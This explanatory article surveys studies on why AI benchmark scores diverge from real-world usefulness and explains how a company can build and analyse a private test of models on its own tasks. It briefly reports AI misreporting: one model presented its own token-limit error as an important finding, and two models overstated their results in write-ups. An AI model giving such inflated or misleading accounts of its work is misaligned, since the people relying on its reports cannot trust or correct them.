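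Epoch AI has tried to approximate a whole job by testing models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, which required models to gather background information and use tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees.

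The organisation would have rejected or revised every one of the results, so that figure does not mean two-thirds of the job was finished. The criteria a model meets may also be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A report with an error like this could be mostly correct and still reach a worthless conclusion.

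A small change in score can also make a large difference to how useful the work is. If a model improves from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 90%, someone still has to check and correct everything it produces, but the last ten points may let an organisation hand the task over to the model. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates chart-making. When Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, none had improved enough to take over the remaining work.

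A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found more gradual progress, with models mostly improving steadily across many tasks at once and making few sudden jumps in narrow areas. Experienced workers provided over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. The study covered only tasks that a language model could plausibly do as text, so it can't show how quickly models are improving at work such as running a meeting or inspecting a building.

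### Open-ended research

Research is a demanding comparison because nobody can write down the right answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that other researchers had worked on but not yet published their answers to. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete the part of a project that coding benchmarks measure and still not produce acceptable research.

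Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The experiments cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. A test built from real work goes out of date like any other benchmark, and these models already knew of the human method, so their improvement can't be credited entirely to better research ability.

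### Patients and medical chatbots

A model can also have the right knowledge and still not help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom doctor-written descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or call an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use either one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home.

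When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without the models.

The conversation records suggest why. Participants often left out important symptoms, and sometimes they left the right condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. A simulated patient is a language model and probably describes its symptoms more completely than a worried person would.

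The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Current models have more knowledge and may generate better follow-up questions, so the figures shouldn't be applied to them. But a new exam score can't show whether the problem persists, because the older models were already good at identifying the condition when given all the facts.

### The "37% gap"

The experiment in Sushant Mehta's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ran six AI agents on 300 business-style tasks and measured their cost, speed, accuracy, reliability and compliance with rules. It did not compare the agents' benchmark scores with their later results inside companies. Articles about business software often say that AI agents perform 37% worse in real use than in tests, and they usually cite this paper as the source. Because the experiment made no such comparison, buyers cannot estimate an agent's performance in real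 work by lowering its published score by 37%.

The paper's consistency figures are more useful. Agents that succeeded 60% of the time on a single run succeeded on all eight runs only 25% of the time. If every task had a 60% chance of success on each independent run, the chance of eight successes in a row would be about 1.7%. The actual figure of 25% is much higher, which means the agents could do some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. A company that can identify the tasks an agent does dependably could use the agent for those now, even though its average score looks poor.

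### Six causes of the gap

A score can differ from real results for at least six reasons, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Would better training close it? | Would better prompting close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated scores | Only by raising real ability to match | No |
| Unstated requirements | Partly | Mostly, if someone knows the requirements |
| Missing context | Rarely | Mostly, if the information is written down |
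| Quality standards that no test checks | Largely | Partly |
| The way people use the model | Partly | Only if the users learn to do it |
| Slow organisational change | No | No |

An inflated benchmark score is a measurement error. Better instructions can improve the model's work, but they can't correct a score inflated by questions that leaked into the training data. Training on a broad range of tasks may eventually raise real performance to the published score, while more training on the benchmark itself would only widen the gap.

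Score inflation can't explain METR's 24-point gap between test results and maintainers' decisions, because both were based on the same patches. A model that had memorised a project's original fix would have done well with both the tests and the maintainers. If some models did remember fixes, maintainers would probably accept an even smaller share of their patches for new issues.

Unstated requirements are things a client expects but doesn't mention, such as a project's rules for naming functions. Someone who knows these rules can add them to the instructions once and reuse those instructions. Training can teach a model to follow the most common conventions and to ask when a request is ambiguous, but it can't teach a preference that only one client has and has never expressed.

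An agent can fail because it lacks context, meaning information about the situation. For example, an agent without records of the team's past decisions may propose a change that the team tried and abandoned last year. Even a perfectly trained model would make this mistake. Access to old discussions and documents would often prevent it, but much of what experienced employees know isn't in any document.

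Some standards are hard to put into words. The Epoch AI designers gave Fable 5.1 many examples of their style, and it still produced a cluttered chart. More detailed instructions might have improved that chart, but they wouldn't teach the model to recognize clutter in other charts. Training on expert reviewers' judgements might teach it to do so, though this is expensive.

How people use a model matters most when they don't know what to tell it. The medical study used the same model and situation with and without a person involved, so nearly all of the difference in results must have come from the conversation between the person and the model. Advice on writing better prompts would help only the patients who read it, but a model that asked the right questions, or a form that collected the symptoms first, could help the rest.

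The last cause would remain even if models made no mistakes. Suppose a change to a company's software takes ten working days, two for writing it and eight for waiting on review, approval and release. A model that writes it instantly saves only two days. To save more, the company has to change how it reviews and approves work, and it may have good legal or safety reasons not to rush those steps.

Customers also change what they ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. A fixed set of past projects can't show how well models do the new kinds of work people commission once they have AI.

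No study has measured how much each of the six causes contributes to the gap. The studies with the cleanest designs each isolate one or two causes, in one field and with models that are now old.

### How benchmarks can understate usefulness

All the causes so far make real results worse than scores suggest, but there are also reasons to expect the opposite.

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt, but in real work people ask for corrections. If a reviewer accepts half of a model's first attempts, and the model can use the reviewer's comments to fix 60% of the rest, the reviewer will accept 80% after one round of feedback. The Center for AI Safety saw some of this benefit when it added a critic to its freelance tests, even though the critic was another agent and not a person.

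Users also choose which tasks to give a model, so it may succeed more often for them than it does on a benchmark. For example, a model might average 50% on a benchmark because it succeeds on 90% of one half of the tasks and 10% of the other half. A user who has learned which tasks it does well can give it only those and see it succeed 90% of the time. Unfinished work can also be useful, since correcting a flawed draft may be quicker than writing one from scratch.

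Tests can also reject valid work, as OpenAI found when it audited coding benchmarks, but this probably had little effect on METR's results. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one of those issues. METR had not chosen the patches at random, but correcting for the error rate in this sample hardly changed its findings.

The case for hidden usefulness is therefore strongest where a knowledgeable person works closely with the model, and weaker where an agent works alone. But every round of feedback takes someone's time, and METR's first trial showed that users' own impressions of that time are unreliable.

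The same caution applies to the stories companies tell about new models. An engineer at the software company Vercel told Anthropic that his team had pushed projects along for weeks with other models, then finished them and got them approved in days with Fable 5.2. He may be right, but Anthropic chose which customers to quote. Franzen suggests that engineering teams instead measure for themselves how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent.

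## Running a test on your own tasks

No published benchmark contains an insurer's own invoices, policies and fraud cases, so the insurer has to build a private test from its own work to find out how well a model would handle them. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends using public benchmarks to rule out weak models and a private test to choose among the rest. In its hypothetical example, a model that scores 92% on SWE-bench does worse on a company's code than one that scores 88%, because the second follows the company's instructions more closely.

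### Write down the decision

The first step, before collecting any tasks, is to write down what decision the test will inform and which result would lead to which choice. The insurer may want to choose between two models or find out whether any model can pay claims without a person's approval.

Someone choosing between models needs tasks of middling difficulty, as Microsoft advises, because tasks that every model passes or every model fails don't show which is better. To decide whether to use a model at all, they need the normal mix of work, including easy tasks. Suppose 70% of an insurer's claims are routine and both models handle 98% of those correctly, while on the other 30%, model A succeeds 70% of the time and model B 50%. Across all claims, A handles 90% correctly and B 84%. If the insurer tested only the harder claims, it would rightly prefer A but badly underestimate how much of the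 work either model could do.

### Sample recent work, including the dull and awkward parts

The test should use a random sample from a log of everything that arrived in, say, the last three months. Staff who choose tasks from memory tend to choose interesting ones, and a folder of finished work leaves out whatever people abandoned. The sample should keep tasks with crooked photographs, missing documents or two invoices scanned into one file. It should also keep claims where the right response is to ask the customer for more information, and the test should count that response as correct. Recent tasks reflect the company's current rules and are less likely to be in a model's training data.

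A purely random sample can miss rare cases. If 2% of claims involve fire damage, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. Sampling rare and routine claims separately, then weighting each group by its real share, avoids this problem. If routine claims make up 95% of the total, and a model succeeds on 90% of them and 40% of the rare ones, its weighted score is 87.5%. A plain average of 50 routine and 50 rare claims would give 65%.

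It helps to record how you drew the sample. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge can change both how agents rank and the decision to deploy one.

### Keep the tasks private

Testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its provider. The buyer can ask for a contract under which the provider stores nothing, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The second option gives the most privacy but limits the choice of models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR looks for outside hosts that retain no data when it tests open-weight models through them, because some of its tasks are private.

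The reference answers can stay inside the company unless a commercial model does the grading. That model's provider would receive both the questions and the answers, so the company needs the same contract with it.

### Set the standard before reading any answers

A reviewer who reads a fluent answer first may lower the standard to fit it, so it helps to write down in advance what an acceptable answer must contain. For a repair claim, the payment must be correct, the decision must cite the right clause, and the answer must not invent a missing document.

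A pass-or-fail standard shows how much of the work the company could use without revision. A list of criteria with partial credit gives more detail and reveals smaller improvements, but it needs a pass mark too. In Epoch AI's test on its own work, even the models that met most of the criteria produced nothing the organisation would have used without revision.

It helps to try the standard on some old human work first. If claims that the company was happy with fail the standard, either the standard is too strict or the company has been too lenient, and it is better to find out which before scoring any model.

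### Choose the grader

| Grader | Reasons to use it | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Cheap, fast and identical every time | Covers only what someone thought to check |
| Expert review | Can judge quality and notice unexpected faults | Slow and costly, and experts disagree |
| Model as judge | Can read thousands of long answers | May accept work that only looks good |

Most jobs need both automatic checks and expert review. A program can check the insurer's payments, but an investigator has to judge whether a claim looks suspicious. The expert's time also matters. Testing two models on 100 tasks with five attempts each produces 1,000 answers, and an expert who spends 15 minutes on each would need 250 hours. Reading one attempt per task from each model takes 50 hours, and the automatic check can cover the rest.

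A judge model needs its own test. On the freelance projects described earlier, one judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's results as people did. To test a judge, experts can grade about 50 answers that it passed and 50 that it failed, without knowing its verdicts. This check is needed for each model being compared, because the judge may be more lenient toward one model's style than another's.

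### Run the model as you will use it

A buyer should test each model in the harness and at the effort setting it would deploy, with the files and instructions its staff would use. Equal computation matters in general comparisons of models, but a buyer needs to compare the two products it could buy.

Costs also depend on the setup. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* says two other outlets reached contradictory findings on cost. It attributes the contradiction to differences in the prompts, the effort setting, the harness and the share of input that the provider had already processed and stored.

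A useful test records the cost of every attempt and the time someone needs to correct it. Suppose reviewers accept 70% of model A's answers and 62% of model B's, but a rejected answer takes 40 minutes to fix with A and 10 with B. Correction then averages 12 minutes per task for A and just under 4 for B, so B saves more work despite its lower score.

### Include human work and hide its source

A 75% acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same reviewers accept human work, which is why METR also had maintainers review old human patches. The people who normally do the job can provide this comparison by completing some of the same tasks. Putting all the answers in one format and shuffling them helps hide their source, which matters because reviewers who know that an answer came from a model may judge it more harshly or more generously. It is worth asking reviewers afterwards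 to guess the source of each answer, since the review was not really blind if they usually guess right.

The choice of people matters too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the human completion times behind METR's original time horizons. He estimates that METR had about three successful human attempts per task, mostly from people recruited through its employees' contacts. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and they had little background on the tasks. When METR compared such people with its own engineers on problems from its own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

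Other evidence suggests that the graph's doubling time is fairly reliable, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph is worthless. But a company that wants to know whether a model saves money needs the actual level, so it should time its own staff, at their usual pay and with their usual access to records.

When people do the tasks for comparison, their failed attempts should count too. METR bases its estimates of how long tasks take people on successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed ones would raise the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

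### How many tasks to use

If a model succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Number of tasks | Margin around a score of 60% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points |
| 25 | 19 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

A model that scores 60% on 100 tasks could have a true success rate from about 50% to 70%. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many tasks.

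Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten tasks. That is enough to reveal a broken harness or a model that can't do the work, but too few to choose between two good models. Epoch AI's test on its own work had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff examined the results closely, so the test gave good evidence of how models fail, but it had too few tasks to give a precise success rate.

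Adding new tasks reduces the error in a score more than repeating the same ones. Suppose a model scores 60% overall, and two-thirds of the variance in its results comes from some tasks being harder than others. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is 4.9 points. With 20 tasks and five attempts at each, also 100 attempts in total, it is 9.4 points. Making five attempts at all 100 tasks lowers the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.2 points. Repeated attempts are useful mainly for measuring how consistent the model is.

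### Comparing models on the same tasks

When two models take separate tests of 100 tasks each, one of them may simply get easier tasks. Giving both models the same tasks removes that source of error. Here is a made-up result:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 54 | 12 |
| A fails | 2 | 32 |

A scores 66% and B scores 56%. If these scores came from separate tests, the 10-point difference would have a margin of about 13 points, so chance could explain it. But the models had the same result on 86 tasks, and those tasks can't show which model is better. If A alone succeeds on b tasks and B alone succeeds on c, the standard error of the difference is:

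√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(14 − 1) / 100 ≈ 3.6 points

The margin of error is now 7 points, so A's true lead is probably between 3 and 17 points. A simpler check also suggests that A is ahead. A won 12 of the 14 tasks on which the models differed, and 14 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.3% of the time.

Detecting a small difference between models still takes a large test. If two models get different results on 15% of tasks, about 110 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 10 points, while a lead of 5 points takes about 460. A buyer who can't collect that many should treat the models as equal and choose by cost.

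### Measuring consistency

An average score doesn't show whether a model will succeed on the same task tomorrow. If a model has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

At 95% per attempt the figure is 66%, and at 99% it is 92%.

Two models with the same average score can behave differently. Suppose the first always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, while the second has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task.

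| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 (at least one success in eight) | 50% | 99.6% |
| pass^8 (eight successes in eight) | 50% | 0.4% |

The second model is better for someone who can easily recognise a correct answer, because trying again almost always works. The first is better for a company that can't check every answer but can learn which tasks to give it. You couldn't see this difference from the average alone or from pass@8 alone.

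To estimate pass^k, run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a model succeeds in five of six runs, the estimate for three successes in a row is 10/20, or 50%. Averaging these estimates over all tasks gives pass^k. Raising the overall score to the kth power gives the wrong answer when some tasks are harder than others. For the first model in the table, it would give a pass^8 of 0.4% instead of 50%.

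Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency for 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. They ran each task five times. For a task that a model solves in a share p of its runs, their consistency score is:

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. It measures steadiness separately from success, so a model that fails every run also scores 1. With only five runs, a model that truly succeeds half the time will average about 0.2 rather than 0, because chance makes some tasks look steadier than they are.

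Consistency was low for every model, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of new releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Setting the temperature to zero, where a model allowed it, did not make the runs identical, because small differences in how servers do arithmetic can change the output.

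The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. Many models were sensitive to the rewording, though most handled tool failures and changes in data format well. A buyer can copy the experiment by asking several employees to write the same request in their own words.

The customer service results come from 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. With so few tasks, a success rate can be off by up to 19 points, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any one model's position.

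How much consistency a buyer needs depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant whose work someone reviews, but not for a system that acts alone. They suggest setting minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it leaves a pilot.

### From 50% to 80% success

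METR's time horizons show how quickly the usable range of tasks shrinks when the work has to be more dependable. METR fits a curve to each model's results that, in simplified form, is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, less than a fifth as long. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8. Extending the curve gives horizons of about 9 minutes at 90% success and half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

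A model may always solve some tasks at its 50% horizon and always fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could identify the tasks it always solved could rely on GPT-5 for tasks well beyond its 80% horizon.

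In a more recent example from real work, OpenAI's agents had an estimated 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's data at 80% success, and his ratios imply a horizon of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An agent that completes nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks may therefore reach 80% success only on very short ones. These horizons cover whatever tasks staff chose to hand over, including some that may have been impossible, so they are not directly comparable with METR's.

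### How a private test wears out

Even if the tasks stay secret, a test becomes less reliable each time a company uses it to choose a model, an instruction or a setting, because the choices fit those particular tasks a little more closely. Part of the winning score is then luck, as it is when a developer releases the best of many versions. Among 20 combinations of model, instruction and setting, each with a true success rate of 60%, the best could score about 69% on 100 tasks, and the effect grows with every round.

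Dividing the tasks before starting keeps a company from judging a system on the same tasks it used to tune it. METR uses a small development set to choose a harness and fix faults, then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. A company with 200 tasks might use 50 for development and 100 for the final comparison, and save the last 50 for next year. If a system does much better on the development tasks than on the final ones, the company has probably tuned it too closely to the development tasks.

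Tasks also become less useful as a test the more they are shared. Each run sends them to another provider, and staff may paste them into a chatbot or send a vendor the failed tasks as examples. If the vendor fixes those examples, the score will improve whether or not the general problem is fixed. It is better to report a fault with a new example and keep the test task private.

### Private benchmarks also fill up

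Even a perfectly secret test stops separating models once they all do well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, examined this in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to distinguish and are near the highest level anyone has reached. Their index uses the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅, and the standard error of the difference:

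saturation = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index approaches 1 as the top five scores converge. On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, though chance could explain that trend.

The researchers found no meaningful difference in how quickly public and private benchmarks saturated, though they had expected public ones to saturate faster. Switching from multiple choice to written answers made no clear difference either. Larger tests resisted saturation better, and so did tests written by experts, at least compared with others of similar age.

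The "nearly half" figure depends on how the study calculates the standard error. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the study replaces the number of questions with its square root, so it treats a 10,000-question test as if it had 100. If the top-ranked model scores 92% on that test and the fifth-ranked model scores 90%, the index is 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. With the full 10,000 questions, it would be almost zero. When the researchers used the full question counts, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, of which the study has five.

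A different weakness of the secrecy finding is that only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the true share of private benchmarks that become saturated could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study doesn't support the idea that secrecy makes a benchmark last longer, but it can't rule out a fairly large benefit.

If leaked questions were the main reason scores converge near the top, private benchmarks should have remained useful for longer. The result therefore fits the view that much of the rise reflects real progress, but it also fits the view that developers train on similar tasks without ever seeing the questions. The index can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't measure inflation, because five models with equally inflated scores would look as saturated as five with accurate scores.

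Keeping the test secret is still worthwhile for a buyer because it prevents leaked answers from inflating scores. Scores may still rise as models get better at the work, which is what the buyer wants. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation of a valid test can mean models have mastered the task. If every model handles 98% of a fair sample of the insurer's claims, the insurer no longer needs a test to choose between them and can buy the cheapest.

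### When to replace tasks

A task needs replacing when its answer has leaked, the company's rules have changed, or reviewers find that the standard was wrong. A larger part of the test needs replacing when scores are too close to tell the models apart but the remaining differences still matter, for instance because some models fail on the most expensive claims. Easy tasks can stay in a test that estimates overall success, but they don't help compare models.

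A test gives imprecise results when it runs out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had too few tasks of that length.

Scores on the new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one, so the old models need to be run again after the tasks change. This isn't always possible. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. Replacing a quarter of the tasks at a time makes the change easier to follow, because you can run the current model on both versions and the two still share most of their tasks.

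The test is worth running again whenever the provider updates the model or the company changes its harness or instructions. The system can change even when the product name stays the same.

### When a trial in real use is better

A fixed test works best when the model receives a complete task and returns a result that someone can judge soon afterwards. A small trial is better when success depends on a conversation with a customer, when mistakes appear weeks later, or when the model helps an employee and the aim is to measure how much time it saves. The medical study described earlier shows the danger of skipping such a trial, since models that did well on their own did not help the people who used them.

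Rare errors are another reason for a trial. If a model makes a serious mistake on one claim in 500, a test of 100 claims has only an 18% chance of including one, while a trial of 1,000 claims has an 86% chance. Even 1,000 claims without a serious mistake would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

A trial costs more than a test and can harm customers, so it suits one or two finalists better than a long list of candidates. The safest way to begin is to let the model process live claims while employees make every decision without seeing its output. This measures accuracy on current work but not the time saved. The insurer can next assign claims at random to employees with and without the model, and measure total handling time, corrections and later complaints. Without random assignment, employees will probably give the model the claims that suit it.

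Before the trial starts, the insurer should decide how long it will last and which errors would end it early. If the model passes, employees no longer need to check every claim, but they should keep checking a random sample, because both the claims and the model will change.
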